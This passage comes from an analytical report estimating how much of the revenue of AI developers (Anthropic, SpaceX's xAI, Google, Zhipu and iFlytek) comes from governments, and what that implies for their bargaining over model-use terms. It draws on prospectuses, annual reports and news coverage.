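No published figure shows what the withdrawal cost. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If the two models had provided a tenth of that, and no customer had switched to another Claude model, Anthropic would have lost $150 million in 12 days, the same amount it cut from its annual public-sector forecast after the federal ban. The tenth is a guess, and many customers would have switched, but the comparison shows how quickly a restriction on every customer can cost more than losing government contracts.

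Anthropic also responded differently to the two demands. It had months to negotiate over the "lawful use" clause, refused it, and won a court order against much of the punishment. It complied with the export restriction, giving up sales to customers unconnected to the dispute. The demands are not equivalent, since stopping sales of a model did not require Anthropic to allow a use it considered dangerous. Nothing suggests that the restriction changed its position on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department had lifted the restriction by early October.

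## xAI and Google inside larger companies

Anthropic sells little besides Claude, so a cancelled government contract costs it only Claude sales. xAI and Google belong to larger companies that do other business with the government. SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches military satellites and astronauts for the US government, and a dispute over Grok could affect those contracts too.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

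xAI acquired the social network X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its June share offering. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before they merged. SpaceX paid in shares, and the deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX’s AI Unit Brought In More Revenue Than Starlink Last Quarter* (2026). In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI. The Insider's *SpaceX в проспекте IPO показала убыток в $2,47 млрд от ИИ* dates the merger announcement to that month, but SpaceX had already owned xAI for three months by then.

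xAI therefore signed its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon as an independent company, but the Pentagon now negotiates over Grok with the company that launches most of its satellites.

Because Musk controlled all the companies involved, SpaceX restated its accounts as if it had owned X and xAI all along, so its 2025 figures include both. According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing*, 61% of that year's revenue came from connectivity, which is mostly the Starlink satellite internet service, 22% from rockets and spacecraft, and 17% from AI, which consists of Grok, X and data centres.

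### Two government shares

The US government supplied 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, about $3.9 billion of $18.67 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026), citing a footnote to the accounts. The figure covers only US federal agencies, so SpaceX's total share from all governments must be at least as high.

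The federal share of SpaceX's revenue was 25.2% in 2023 and 24.2% in 2024. It fell in 2025 because federal payments rose by about 15% while the rest of the business grew faster. The 15% estimate is based on SpaceX's 33% revenue growth in 2025, which implies 2024 revenue of about $14 billion and federal payments that year of about $3.4 billion.

SpaceX's main federal customers were NASA, the Department of War, the General Services Administration and intelligence agencies, according to *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026). They bought mostly launches, spacecraft and satellite services, along with some AI products. SpaceX does not publish how much they spent on AI.

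The AI business earned about $3.2 billion in 2025. The only federal AI money on public record for that year is the $2 million the Pentagon obligated in July. If the Pentagon had spent the agreement's $200 million ceiling at an even pace, it would have paid about $46 million by the end of December.

| 2025 | AI business | All of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $3.2 billion | $18.67 billion |
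| Revenue from the US government | $2 million on record, $46 million at the ceiling's pace | about $3.9 billion |
| Percentage of revenue | 0.06% to 1.4% | 20.9% |

The percentages for the AI business are illustrative and leave out any federal advertising on X and any Grok sales outside the Pentagon agreement. But federal agencies would have had to spend about $660 million on AI products in 2025, far more than the recorded amount, for the federal share of the AI business's revenue to match the whole company's 20.9%.

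Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) points out that SpaceX's federal share of revenue would probably be higher without X and xAI. Excluding the AI business, and assuming it earned almost nothing from the government, raises the share to about 25%.

The AI business's revenue is a poor guide to Grok's because it includes revenue from X. The AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once earned in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Advertising and subscriptions on X probably made up most of the $818 million, so the Pentagon probably accounted for a larger share of Grok's revenue than of the AI business's.

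### Revenue from renting out computers

The AI business has since changed so much that its revenue is even less useful for measuring Grok's dependence on the government.

| Quarter of 2026 | AI revenue | SpaceX revenue | AI as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $0.82 billion | $4.69 billion | 17% |
| April–June | $2.56 billion | $7.81 billion | 33% |
| July–September | $7.56 billion | about $13 billion | nearly 60% |

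The $13 billion is an estimate. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that total revenue rose 161.4% from the same quarter of 2025, when it was probably about $5 billion.

Much of the growth came from renting computing power to other AI developers. These agreements brought in $1.6 billion of second-quarter AI revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the third quarter's increase to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. Rent from competitors makes the AI business look less dependent on government, but it does not replace a government customer for Grok.

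SpaceX's biggest tenant is Anthropic. A customer SpaceX identified only as "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. The Next Web suggested in *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* that the second-quarter figure pointed to Anthropic, and Bloomberg later identified Customer B as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic's payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but after set periods in January and March 2027 it can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

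Another buyer, "Customer A", supplied 16.6% of third-quarter revenue, or roughly $2.2 billion. It could be the US government, the only customer above 10% in 2025, though $2.2 billion is more than double what the government paid in an average quarter that year. It could also be Google, which reportedly pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing. That would come to $2.3 billion over two and a half months. If Customer A is Google, the federal share of SpaceX's revenue has probably dropped below 10%, because SpaceX would otherwise be expected to list the government too.

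The lease to Anthropic would also give SpaceX a strong commercial reason to oppose any return of Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. The ban would have covered SpaceX as a military contractor, but the California court had suspended it by the time Anthropic announced the lease in May.

### What SpaceX could lose by refusing terms

If the Pentagon asked for a use of Grok that xAI's engineers considered dangerous, managers looking only at the AI business could refuse and lose little revenue. The Pentagon has committed $2 million and could spend an average of $100 million a year.

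Musk runs SpaceX and was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the share offering, so he decides for both the rocket business and Grok and would have to consider the whole company. If a refusal led federal agencies to cut their other business with SpaceX by 2.6%, the company would lose another $100 million a year. The 20.9% share is therefore the better guide to the money at risk in a decision about Grok's terms.

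SpaceX warned investors that its business could suffer if it failed to maintain important relationships with US agencies. It said these relationships may depend on which party controls the presidency or Congress, and that the government can end or shrink contracts for its own convenience. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) connects this risk to Musk's personal closeness to the Trump administration. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX expects trouble.

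The government would also find it hard to carry out a threat to withhold launch work from SpaceX. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch programme and all five US missions that carried cargo or crew to the International Space Station. New satellite work would be easier to withhold. In the second quarter of 2026 SpaceX won more than $6 billion in multi-year federal contracts for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and the government could give the next such contract to another company.

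During a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025, Trump threatened on social media to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, yet SpaceX's federal revenue rose that year. This is only moderate evidence that SpaceX is safe from such threats, because most of that revenue came from contracts signed earlier, and a lost award might not show up in the accounts for years. Trump and Musk also reconciled, so the administration never had to decide how far to carry the threat.

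Federal agencies have power over SpaceX as regulators as well as customers. The company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration for its launches and spectrum approvals from the Federal Communications Commission for its satellites. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* describes plans for computing satellites that could require constellations of up to one million, all subject to official approval. Delays to these approvals could cost SpaceX more than losing every Grok contract.

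Accepting the government's terms also has drawbacks. SpaceX warned that customers may see it as closely aligned with the US government or military, which could put off foreign governments and some companies. It also told investors that it may put its own launches, including those for its orbital computing plans, ahead of additional government contracts, which suggests that losing federal work is not its main fear.

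In May 2026 SpaceX accepted the Pentagon's "lawful operational use" term for classified networks. This does not prove that SpaceX's government revenue influenced the decision, because Musk may have had no objection to the term. No public record shows xAI asking for limits like Anthropic's.

### Google's sales and Alphabet's revenue

Google's government share is small by any measure. Alphabet reported about $403 billion in revenue for 2025, including about $59 billion from Google Cloud. Google Cloud sells computing, storage and office software as well as Gemini, and Alphabet does not separately disclose Gemini's revenue or how much of Google Cloud's revenue comes from governments.

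Google's known federal agreements that involve AI are:

- the July 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon, with its $200 million ceiling
- the OneGov offer, which supplies Gemini to civilian agencies at a token price
- Gemini's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff
- the May 2026 agreement for classified networks, which has no published value
- a share in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon cloud contract with a $9 billion ceiling that Google holds alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle

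To set an upper estimate, the table credits Google with the entire $9 billion cloud contract, although only part of it is for AI, and spreads the money evenly from December 2022 to June 2028. It also counts all 1.3 million Pentagon employees who had used the department's AI tools by May 2026 as having Gemini licences at $15 a month, the normal government price of ChatGPT.

| Agreement | Amount a year | Percentage of Google Cloud | Percentage of Alphabet |
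|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 prototype agreement | $100 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Licences for Pentagon staff | $234 million | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Entire joint cloud contract | $1.6 billion | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Total | about $2 billion | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The AI agreements alone come to about $334 million, or less than 0.1% of Alphabet's revenue. Actual payments are probably far lower, because Google almost certainly receives only a fraction of the cloud contract and agencies rarely pay full price for licences.

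The estimate leaves out state governments, public universities, civilian agencies' ordinary cloud bills and foreign governments. Together these could exceed the Pentagon's purchases, since many public schools and universities pay for Google's office software. An extra $4 billion a year would raise the total to only about 1.5% of Alphabet's revenue, although it would be about 10% of Google Cloud's.

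Google Cloud's managers may therefore care about government customers more than Alphabet's chief executive does. A federal ban would hurt the cloud business's sales to contractors and its reputation for security, but most of Alphabet's advertising revenue would continue. Alphabet's top executives would probably make any decision to refuse the Pentagon, and the direct loss would look small to them.

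The Justice Department's antitrust cases are a bigger threat to Alphabet than the loss of federal sales. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising technology market. In the search case, the department asked the judge to force a sale of the Chrome browser, and the judge refused in September 2025. A remedy that cut Alphabet's revenue by 0.5% would do as much damage as losing every federal purchase in the table.

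The Justice Department's two antitrust cases against Google give the administration some bargaining power, because the department can choose to settle, appeal or ask for tougher remedies. But judges decide the outcome, and several states are also suing, so the administration can't promise Google a favourable result. No public evidence links either case to the terms on which Google sells Gemini to the Pentagon.

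## Zhipu and its public-sector customers

Zhipu is much smaller than any of the American developers but gets a much larger share of its revenue from selling models to the public sector. About a quarter of its revenue in the first half of 2025 probably came from public bodies, and roughly another 12% came from state-owned telecom operators.

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology and which also uses the brand Z.ai, has traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026. To list there, it had to publish a prospectus with several years of accounts and descriptions of its main customers. The percentages below for telecom and public-sector buyers come from *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!*, which highlights the prospectus's customer disclosures and appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

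### Revenue from installations and from the cloud

Zhipu sells its GLM models as on-premise deployments and as a cloud service that customers pay for by subscription or by use. The amounts below are in millions of yuan. The 2025 total and its split come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The second-half figures are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

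| Period | Revenue | On-premise | Cloud | On-premise as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 54.8 | 2.6 | 95.5% |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 112.6 | 11.9 | 90.4% |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 263.9 | 48.5 | 84.5% |
| January–June 2025 | 190.9 | 161.8 | 29.1 | 84.8% |
| July–December 2025 | 533.5 | 372.2 | 161.3 | 69.8% |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 534.0 | 190.4 | 73.7% |

Zhipu's 2025 revenue was US$104.8 million, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026). Anthropic's average daily revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was higher than that.

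Zhipu records on-premise revenue when the customer accepts the installed system. Customers accept many projects late in the year. In 2024 Zhipu recorded 26.8 million yuan of on-premise revenue in the first half and about 237 million in the second. If a city government takes an extra month to accept a system in December, the whole sale can move into the next year's accounts.

### Estimating the government share

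According to ChinaTalk, telecommunications customers supplied 13.6% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and other public-sector customers supplied 29.4%. These figures probably cover only the first six months. ChinaTalk also reports on-premise sales in Malaysia and Singapore of almost 18 million yuan for the nine months, but Zhipu's accounts show 17.9 million yuan for the six months to 30 June. ChinaTalk may have confused Zhipu's reporting period with that of MiniMax, whose prospectus gives nine-month figures and is discussed in the same article.

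Both percentages apply only to on-premise revenue, which was 84.8% of the total in that half-year. Multiplying them by 84.8% gives each group's part of all revenue:

public bodies = 29.4% × 84.8% = 24.9%

telecom operators = 13.6% × 84.8% = 11.5%

Public bodies paid Zhipu about 47.6 million yuan, giving a government share of 24.9% of revenue. Telecom operators paid about 22 million yuan. This report counts them separately because they are state-owned enterprises. Including them would raise the share to 36.4%.

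The estimate assumes that no public body used Zhipu's cloud service. If public bodies had bought the same proportion of cloud services as of on-premise systems, the government share would have been 29.4%, or 43% including the operators. That is unlikely, because public-sector customers in China prefer on-premise deployment for privacy. Zhipu's cloud customers include many programmers, and Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that more than 242,000 developers were paying for its coding plan.

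Zhipu's annual results for 2025 split revenue by deployment type and product, but not by customer industry. A full-year estimate therefore requires assuming that the mix of on-premise customers did not change after June.

| Customers | January–June 2025 | All of 2025, same mix |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies (government share) | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| Telecom operators | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Both | 36.4% | 31.7% |

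The assumption matters because Zhipu earned 70% of its 2025 on-premise revenue in the second half. Public bodies work to annual budgets, and many may have accepted projects just before the year ended. The government share for the year would be 27.1% if public bodies accounted for 40% of on-premise revenue from July to December, and 16.8% if they accounted for 20%.

Public bodies paid Zhipu about 157 million yuan (roughly $23 million) in 2025, or 21.7% of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue from government agencies that year was at most $46 million, twice Zhipu's. Anthropic's government share was below 1% only because its total revenue was more than forty times Zhipu's.

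Public customers may account for a slightly larger share of Zhipu's gross profit than of its revenue, because on-premise work had a gross margin of 48.8% in 2025, compared with 18.9% for the cloud service. If public bodies were as profitable as other on-premise customers, they supplied about 26% of gross profit, or about 77 million yuan. That is very little compared with the 3.18 billion yuan Zhipu spent on research and development that year.

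### State buyers that the figures leave out

The industry figures classify customers by the kind of work they do and give little information about who owns them. One of Zhipu's public-service products monitors bus traffic and predicts arrival times for a city's transport system. The buyer could be the city's transport department, which belongs in the government share, or a city-owned bus company, which does not.

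State-owned enterprises in industries other than telecommunications and public services also buy from Zhipu. Zhipu sells to the financial and energy industries, in which the state owns China's largest banks, oil companies and electricity grids. The largest shareholder of Mengniu, a dairy company that used Zhipu's model for an "AI nutritionist" app, is COFCO, a food group that the central government owns. ChinaTalk nonetheless lists Mengniu among Zhipu's private-sector clients.

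On-premise customers outside telecommunications and the public sector supplied 48.3% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025. The next table shows how much of Zhipu's total revenue would have come from the public sector and state-owned enterprises together if state-owned enterprises accounted for various hypothetical shares of that 48.3%.

| State-owned portion of the other on-premise customers | Public sector and state-owned enterprises, percentage of all revenue |
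|---|---|
| none | 36.4% |
| a quarter | 48.5% |
| half | 60.6% |

State banks and telecom operators may choose Zhipu for ordinary commercial reasons, so the bottom row does not show that Zhipu depends mainly on the state. Only the 24.9% government share consists of customers that the state plainly controls, and even it may include some city-owned companies.

Counting sales through integrators, which combine products from several suppliers into a finished system, would raise the government share, but these sales are harder to estimate. For example, a school district that orders a teaching platform from an integrator may be using a Zhipu model.

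### The largest customers

Zhipu's largest customer accounted for 11% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, or about 21 million yuan, and its five largest accounted for 40%. Zhipu did not name them. ChinaTalk describes the largest as an IT company that hired Zhipu mainly for work on art-related learning, live-streaming e-commerce, cultural tourism, "smart education services" and AI education. Some of that work may have ended up in public schools. If all of it did, and Zhipu had classified the customer as a private business, the government share would rise from 24.9% to about 36%.

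ChinaTalk judges that the second-largest customer was almost certainly China Telecom's Ningxia branch. The prospectus describes the customer's company as a telecom operator with registered capital of 213.1 billion yuan and listings in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of what the branch paid. As the second-largest customer, it supplied no more than the largest customer's 11% of revenue. It also supplied at least 7.25%, the average for the second to fifth customers, which together supplied 29%. The branch therefore paid between about 14 million and 21 million yuan. Zhipu's total on-premise revenue from telecommunications was about 22 million yuan. If Zhipu recorded the branch's purchases there, this one provincial office accounted for between 63% and 95% of that revenue.

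The 11.5% from telecom operators is therefore weak evidence that China's state operators in general had adopted Zhipu's models. That share could fall to almost nothing if one branch finished its project. The central government could in principle tell all the operators to buy from Zhipu, but most of them had bought little or nothing by June 2025.

The choice of Ningxia is also odd for a product meant for telephone subscribers, because the region has only about seven million people. It does have large data centres, which the central government has encouraged companies to build in western China. The branch may have been buying models for a data-centre customer or a local authority. This is a guess, but if it is right, some of the telecom revenue comes indirectly from the public sector.

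Zhipu depended less on its largest customers as it grew. The five largest supplied 61.5% of revenue in 2023 and 45.5% in 2024. One customer paid 59.5 million yuan in 2024, or 19% of revenue. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology.

The Chinese state could still have provided 10% or more of Zhipu's revenue. The US rule that made SpaceX publish its federal share does not apply to Zhipu. Under the international standards Zhipu uses, a company judges whether a government and the bodies it controls are closely integrated enough to count as one customer. If thirty ministries, cities and universities each provided 1% of its revenue, Zhipu could count them separately and correctly report that no customer provided more than 10%.

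### Sales to Malaysia and Singapore

Zhipu also works on what it calls "sovereign AI", in which a country runs a model on computers it controls to avoid depending on a foreign company's service. ChinaTalk found that Zhipu's work in Southeast Asia included "building national and municipal foundation model platforms".

Zhipu's on-premise sales in Malaysia and Singapore rose from 1.1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 17.9 million in the first half of 2025, or 9.4% of its total revenue for that period. On-premise sales in the United States were 0.9 million yuan.

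Private companies may have bought some of the systems, so the overlap between these sales and the public-sector category is unknown. If all 17.9 million yuan came from foreign public bodies and is part of the 47.6 million that public-sector customers paid, Chinese public bodies paid about 30 million. The share of revenue that Beijing or a Chinese city could withhold would then be 15.5% instead of 24.9%.

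Zhipu's revenue comes substantially from customers in China, according to the notes to its annual results, which give no breakdown by country for that reason. In the same results, Zhipu reports a "footprint" in 218 countries and regions, but that figure counts places where people use its products.

The company was also exploring revenue-sharing deals with foreign computing platforms. Under such a deal, a Malaysian ministry might pay a local data-centre operator, which would pass part of the money to Zhipu. Zhipu's customer would then be the operator, so the ministry's purchase would be hard to identify in Zhipu's accounts.

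### The effect of cloud growth

Zhipu's cloud revenue almost quadrupled in 2025, while its on-premise revenue doubled. This shift toward cloud lowered the estimated government share of revenue from 24.9% in the first half of the year to 20.5% in the second, assuming the mix of on-premise customers stayed the same.

The shift probably continued in 2026. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), notes on the company's March earnings call, put annual recurring revenue from Zhipu's API at $250 million, 60 times as much as a year earlier. Other companies' software uses the API to send requests to a model. At the exchange rate in the South China Morning Post's figures, that revenue is about 1.73 billion yuan, nine times the cloud revenue for all of 2025.

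Part of that growth came from Zhipu's API prices, which were 83% higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2025. Customers can also switch to a cheaper model within days if their software allows it. Still, a year at half the March pace would bring in more than Zhipu's entire 2025 revenue.

Bansal (2026) reports that analysts expected Zhipu's cloud revenue to overtake its on-premise revenue in 2026. If the mix of customers stays the same, the government share will be below 14.7% once on-premise revenue is less than half the total, or below 21.5% with telecom operators included.

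The following table illustrates how far the share could fall. Every row assumes 1.73 billion yuan of cloud revenue for 2026, which is the March pace extended over a full year, but each uses a different growth rate for on-premise revenue.

| On-premise revenue in 2026 | Amount | Public bodies | With telecom operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 534 million yuan | 6.9% | 10.2% |
| Half as much again | 801 million yuan | 9.3% | 13.6% |
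| Doubles, as in 2025 | 1,068 million yuan | 11.2% | 16.4% |

In the last row, public bodies would pay Zhipu about 314 million yuan, twice as much as in 2025, but their share of its revenue would halve.

Zhipu has two reasons to keep selling to public bodies even as its cloud business outgrows those sales. On-premise work was more profitable than cloud work in 2025, though its margin had fallen from 66% the year before. It also uses less of Zhipu's own computing power, because the model runs on the customer's machines. Zhipu said demand for its cloud service had exceeded its supply of computing since February 2026. Despite that shortage, it can install a system for a ministry without turning away many cloud customers.

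Public bodies could also start using the cloud service, and some agencies may accept a cloud that runs in a state-approved data centre. On-premise revenue would then no longer track the government share and would understate what the public sector pays.

### Grants and credit

The Chinese state also supports Zhipu with money that is not revenue. Zhipu includes grants in "other income", a line that can also contain items unrelated to the government. Other income was 19.3 million yuan in 2024 and 14.8 million in 2025, when it equaled 2% of revenue.

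Zhipu may have received much more in grants than it recorded as income. A company that receives a grant for research it has not yet done usually records the money as deferred income, then moves it into income as the work proceeds. Zhipu's deferred income rose from 34.8 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 180.1 million a year later. Zhipu did not explain the increase in its results, but it reports advance payments from customers separately, so grants are the most likely source. If grants account for the whole increase, Zhipu received at least 145 million yuan in grants during 2025, nearly as much as the estimated 157 million that public bodies paid as customers.

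Tax relief did little for Zhipu in the same period. It qualifies for a 15% corporate tax rate instead of 25% and can deduct its research spending twice, but it lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 and owed no income tax anyway.

Credit may be more important. At the end of 2025 Zhipu had borrowed 690 million yuan and had 5.2 billion yuan in unused bank facilities, more than seven times its annual revenue. Zhipu did not name the banks in its results, but state-owned banks dominate lending in China. Few banks anywhere would offer a company with Zhipu's losses so much credit based on its sales alone. State backing may have reassured the lenders, as may the share offering Zhipu was about to complete.

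### State investors and their rights

Zhipu raised more than 8.36 billion yuan from investors before its listing. ChinaTalk calls it a "state-fund darling" and contrasts it with MiniMax, which has taken less government money. News reports in March 2025 described investments of 1 billion yuan by state-backed funds in Hangzhou, 500 million by a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, and 300 million by Chengdu. Together, these investments were about two and a half times Zhipu's 2025 revenue.

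City funds usually invest partly to attract companies to their area, so those that invest in Zhipu may expect it to open offices there or build a model for local industry. Competition among cities also gives Zhipu some bargaining power, because it can take its next project to whichever city offers the best terms.

The state's total stake in Zhipu is harder to work out than the amounts individual cities invested. A broker's report by Cui, Ying and colleagues (2026) lists a Suzhou fund with 8.65% as a main shareholder. The fund's Chinese name suggests a link to Legend Capital, a venture firm. Venture firms' investors can include state pension funds and city governments, so adding up the state's stake would mean tracing who stands behind each fund.

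Before the listing, Zhipu's investors held redemption rights, which let them demand that the company buy back their shares under agreed conditions. A common condition in such deals is that the company fails to list by a deadline. Zhipu recorded these rights as a debt of 10.1 billion yuan at the end of 2025, when it had 2.3 billion yuan in cash, so it could not have paid if many investors had redeemed their shares at once. This gave the investors, including any state funds among them, considerable power over the company.

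That power ended when Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026. The investors' claims became ordinary shares, and their special rights lapsed. A state fund now has the same rights as other holders of those shares, chiefly to vote and to sell. A group of founders and managers who have agreed to vote together held 33% before the offering. The new shares reduced that to about 30%, if none of the group has sold.

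Under Chinese company law, changing a company's articles of association requires two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. State funds could therefore block such changes if together they controlled more than a third of the votes, but they would need other shareholders' support to appoint directors against the founders' wishes. The founders' group can also block most changes on its own when many small shareholders do not vote.

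The state also regulates Zhipu's planned second listing. In June 2026, Zhipu planned to raise 15 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). To sell shares there, a company needs approval from the Shanghai exchange and registration with the national securities regulator. The planned sum was about 95 times the estimated amount that public bodies paid Zhipu for its models in 2025.

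## Other Chinese developers, from iFlytek to MiniMax and DeepSeek

Public bodies supplied about a fifth of Zhipu's revenue in 2025. Their share was probably higher at iFlytek, and it was close to zero at MiniMax. Many Chinese government offices run DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek.

### Market shares in 2024

Zhipu's prospectus includes a ranking of the companies that earned the most from large language models in China in 2024. The research firm Frost & Sullivan compiled it and hid the names of Zhipu's competitors. ChinaTalk worked out the names from the descriptions of the companies. The last column of the table below divides each company's revenue from language models by its total revenue. Alibaba's total is for the year to March 2025.

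| Company | Revenue from language models | Market share | Percentage of the company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 440 million yuan | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Zhipu | 310 million yuan | 6.6% | almost all |
| Alibaba | 300 million yuan | 6.4% | 0.03% |
| SenseTime | 290 million yuan | 6.1% | about 8% |
| Baidu | 220 million yuan | 4.7% | 0.2% |

These percentages are shares of the 4.7 billion yuan that businesses and public bodies spent on language models that year, and exclude the 600 million yuan that consumers spent. The five companies together had only a third of the market.

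The ranking is also old. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that it predates DeepSeek's sudden popularity in early 2025. The market has grown a great deal since then. In March 2026, the annual recurring revenue from Zhipu's API alone equalled 37% of what businesses and public bodies spent on language models in 2024.

According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu said iFlytek ranked first because it sold language models to the large customer base it already had. Many of those customers were schools, hospitals, courts and city governments.

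### iFlytek's public customers

iFlytek earned 27.1 billion yuan in 2025, 37 times as much as Zhipu. The figures below come from its annual report, published in Chinese as 科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026).

| Business | Revenue, million yuan | Percentage of total | Change from 2024 | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 8,967 | 33.1% | +24% | local governments, schools, parents |
| Open platform | 6,088 | 22.5% | +18% | software developers, advertisers |
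| Consumer devices and apps | 3,161 | 11.7% | +16% | individuals |
| Telecom operators | 1,936 | 7.1% | +2% | state-owned operators |
| Digital government | 1,558 | 5.7% | +30% | cities and counties |
| Information engineering | 1,300 | 4.8% | −23% | mostly city projects |
| Cars | 1,240 | 4.6% | +25% | car makers |
| Business AI | 859 | 3.2% | +34% | state-owned enterprises, banks |
| Health | 858 | 3.2% | +24% | local governments, hospitals, patients |
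| Courts, prosecutors and police | 713 | 2.6% | −3% | justice agencies |
| Other | 424 | 1.6% | +10% | various |

Digital government and justice together made up 8.4% of revenue, and nearly all of it must have come from public bodies. Adding information engineering and health raises the figure to 16.3%, though some buyers in those two areas are private.

Education matters most to the estimate, because it brings in a third of iFlytek's revenue and has three kinds of buyer. iFlytek sells district-wide teaching systems to local governments, blackboards and homework-marking machines to schools, and tablet-like "learning machines" to parents. It does not report revenue for each kind of buyer. The next table shows how the government share changes with the share of education revenue that comes from public money, assuming that all revenue from information engineering and health is public money.

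| Part of education revenue paid by public bodies | Estimated government share of iFlytek's revenue |
|---|---|
| a quarter | 24.6% |
| half | 32.9% |
| three quarters | 41.2% |

The government share of iFlytek's revenue seems more likely to be between a quarter and a third than three quarters, because learning machines are among its best-known products and some of its school customers are private. A quarter to a third would be 6.8 to 9 billion yuan a year, more than forty times what public bodies paid Zhipu.

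Most of this money went to things other than language models, including classroom screens, office computers built from Chinese parts, and building work for city projects. iFlytek's government share therefore covers the whole company and is weak evidence about its Spark language models.

iFlytek has its own way of classifying customers, and its "government" category is narrower than the public sector. It labels customers G for government, B for business and C for consumer. In education, G covers systems that a city or county buys for its whole area, while a school that buys its own equipment falls under B. A state school that buys a marking machine with public money is therefore a business customer in iFlytek's terms.

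In the first half of 2026, iFlytek's G revenue fell by 2.65% while its total revenue rose by 6.52% to 11.6 billion yuan, according to 科大讯飞's *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its interim report. The G share of revenue therefore fell by about 9% in relative terms from a year earlier. For example, a share of 30% would have fallen to 27.4%. Sales to state schools may have moved differently.

Some kinds of public business grew. iFlytek's separately listed health subsidiary earned 446 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier, according to 訊飛醫療's *截至2026年6月30日止六個月的中期業績公告* (2026).

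### Wide use, small payments

Public bodies can rely heavily on iFlytek's software without paying much for it. By iFlytek's count, more than 77,000 local clinics across 806 counties and districts use its assistant for doctors. If those clinics had supplied all of iFlytek's 2025 health revenue, each would have paid about 11,000 yuan (roughly $1,600) on average.

The justice business is similar. iFlytek worked with the Supreme People's Court on a telephone and online service for litigants, which now runs in 12 provinces. Prosecutors in Anhui, its home province, use its software on more than 90% of their cases. The company says that in one Shenzhen court, two clerks can do work that used to take ten. These are the seller's claims, but even if iFlytek has exaggerated the savings, the courts would find it awkward to stop using the software. Still, justice agencies supplied only 2.6% of iFlytek's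 revenue.

### State-owned customers and shareholders

The state also buys from iFlytek through state-owned enterprises. Telecom operators accounted for 7.1% of iFlytek's revenue in 2025, and business AI, which it sells largely to state energy companies, airlines and banks, accounted for another 3.2%. Together they come to about 10%, not counting sales to state-owned car makers.

China Mobile is both a customer of iFlytek and its largest shareholder, with 9.65% of the shares in June 2026. The operator and its subsidiaries bought 1.13 billion yuan of products and services from iFlytek in 2025, 4.2% of iFlytek's revenue. One iFlytek director runs China Mobile's technology innovation department. Another, who joined the board in January 2026, is deputy head of the China Mobile division that serves governments and businesses. China Mobile needs speech recognition for its call centres and would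 probably buy some from iFlytek even if it owned no shares, but it is hard to say how much.

The other large state shareholders are much smaller:

- An asset company owned by the University of Science and Technology of China, where iFlytek's founders studied, holds 2.16%.
- The National AI Industry Investment Fund holds 0.80%.

The three state holdings total 12.6%. The founder, Liu Qingfeng, controls 8% directly and through his own company. iFlytek names him as the person in actual control, acting together with the university's asset company, so his control depends partly on a state shareholder.

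The national AI fund bought its shares in April 2026, when iFlytek raised 4 billion yuan from 14 investors. A state fund for joint military and civilian technology also took part. At the issue price of 44.33 yuan, the AI fund's shares cost 850 million yuan, slightly more than iFlytek's net profit for 2025.

iFlytek also recorded 636 million yuan of one-off government grants in 2025, equal to about three quarters of its net profit of 839 million. Without grants and other one-off items, the profit was 264 million. The grants are tied to research projects, and iFlytek says it paid more than 1.6 billion yuan in tax, which is more than it received in these grants. But its profits are thin enough that losing the grants would noticeably reduce them.

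### How late payment works

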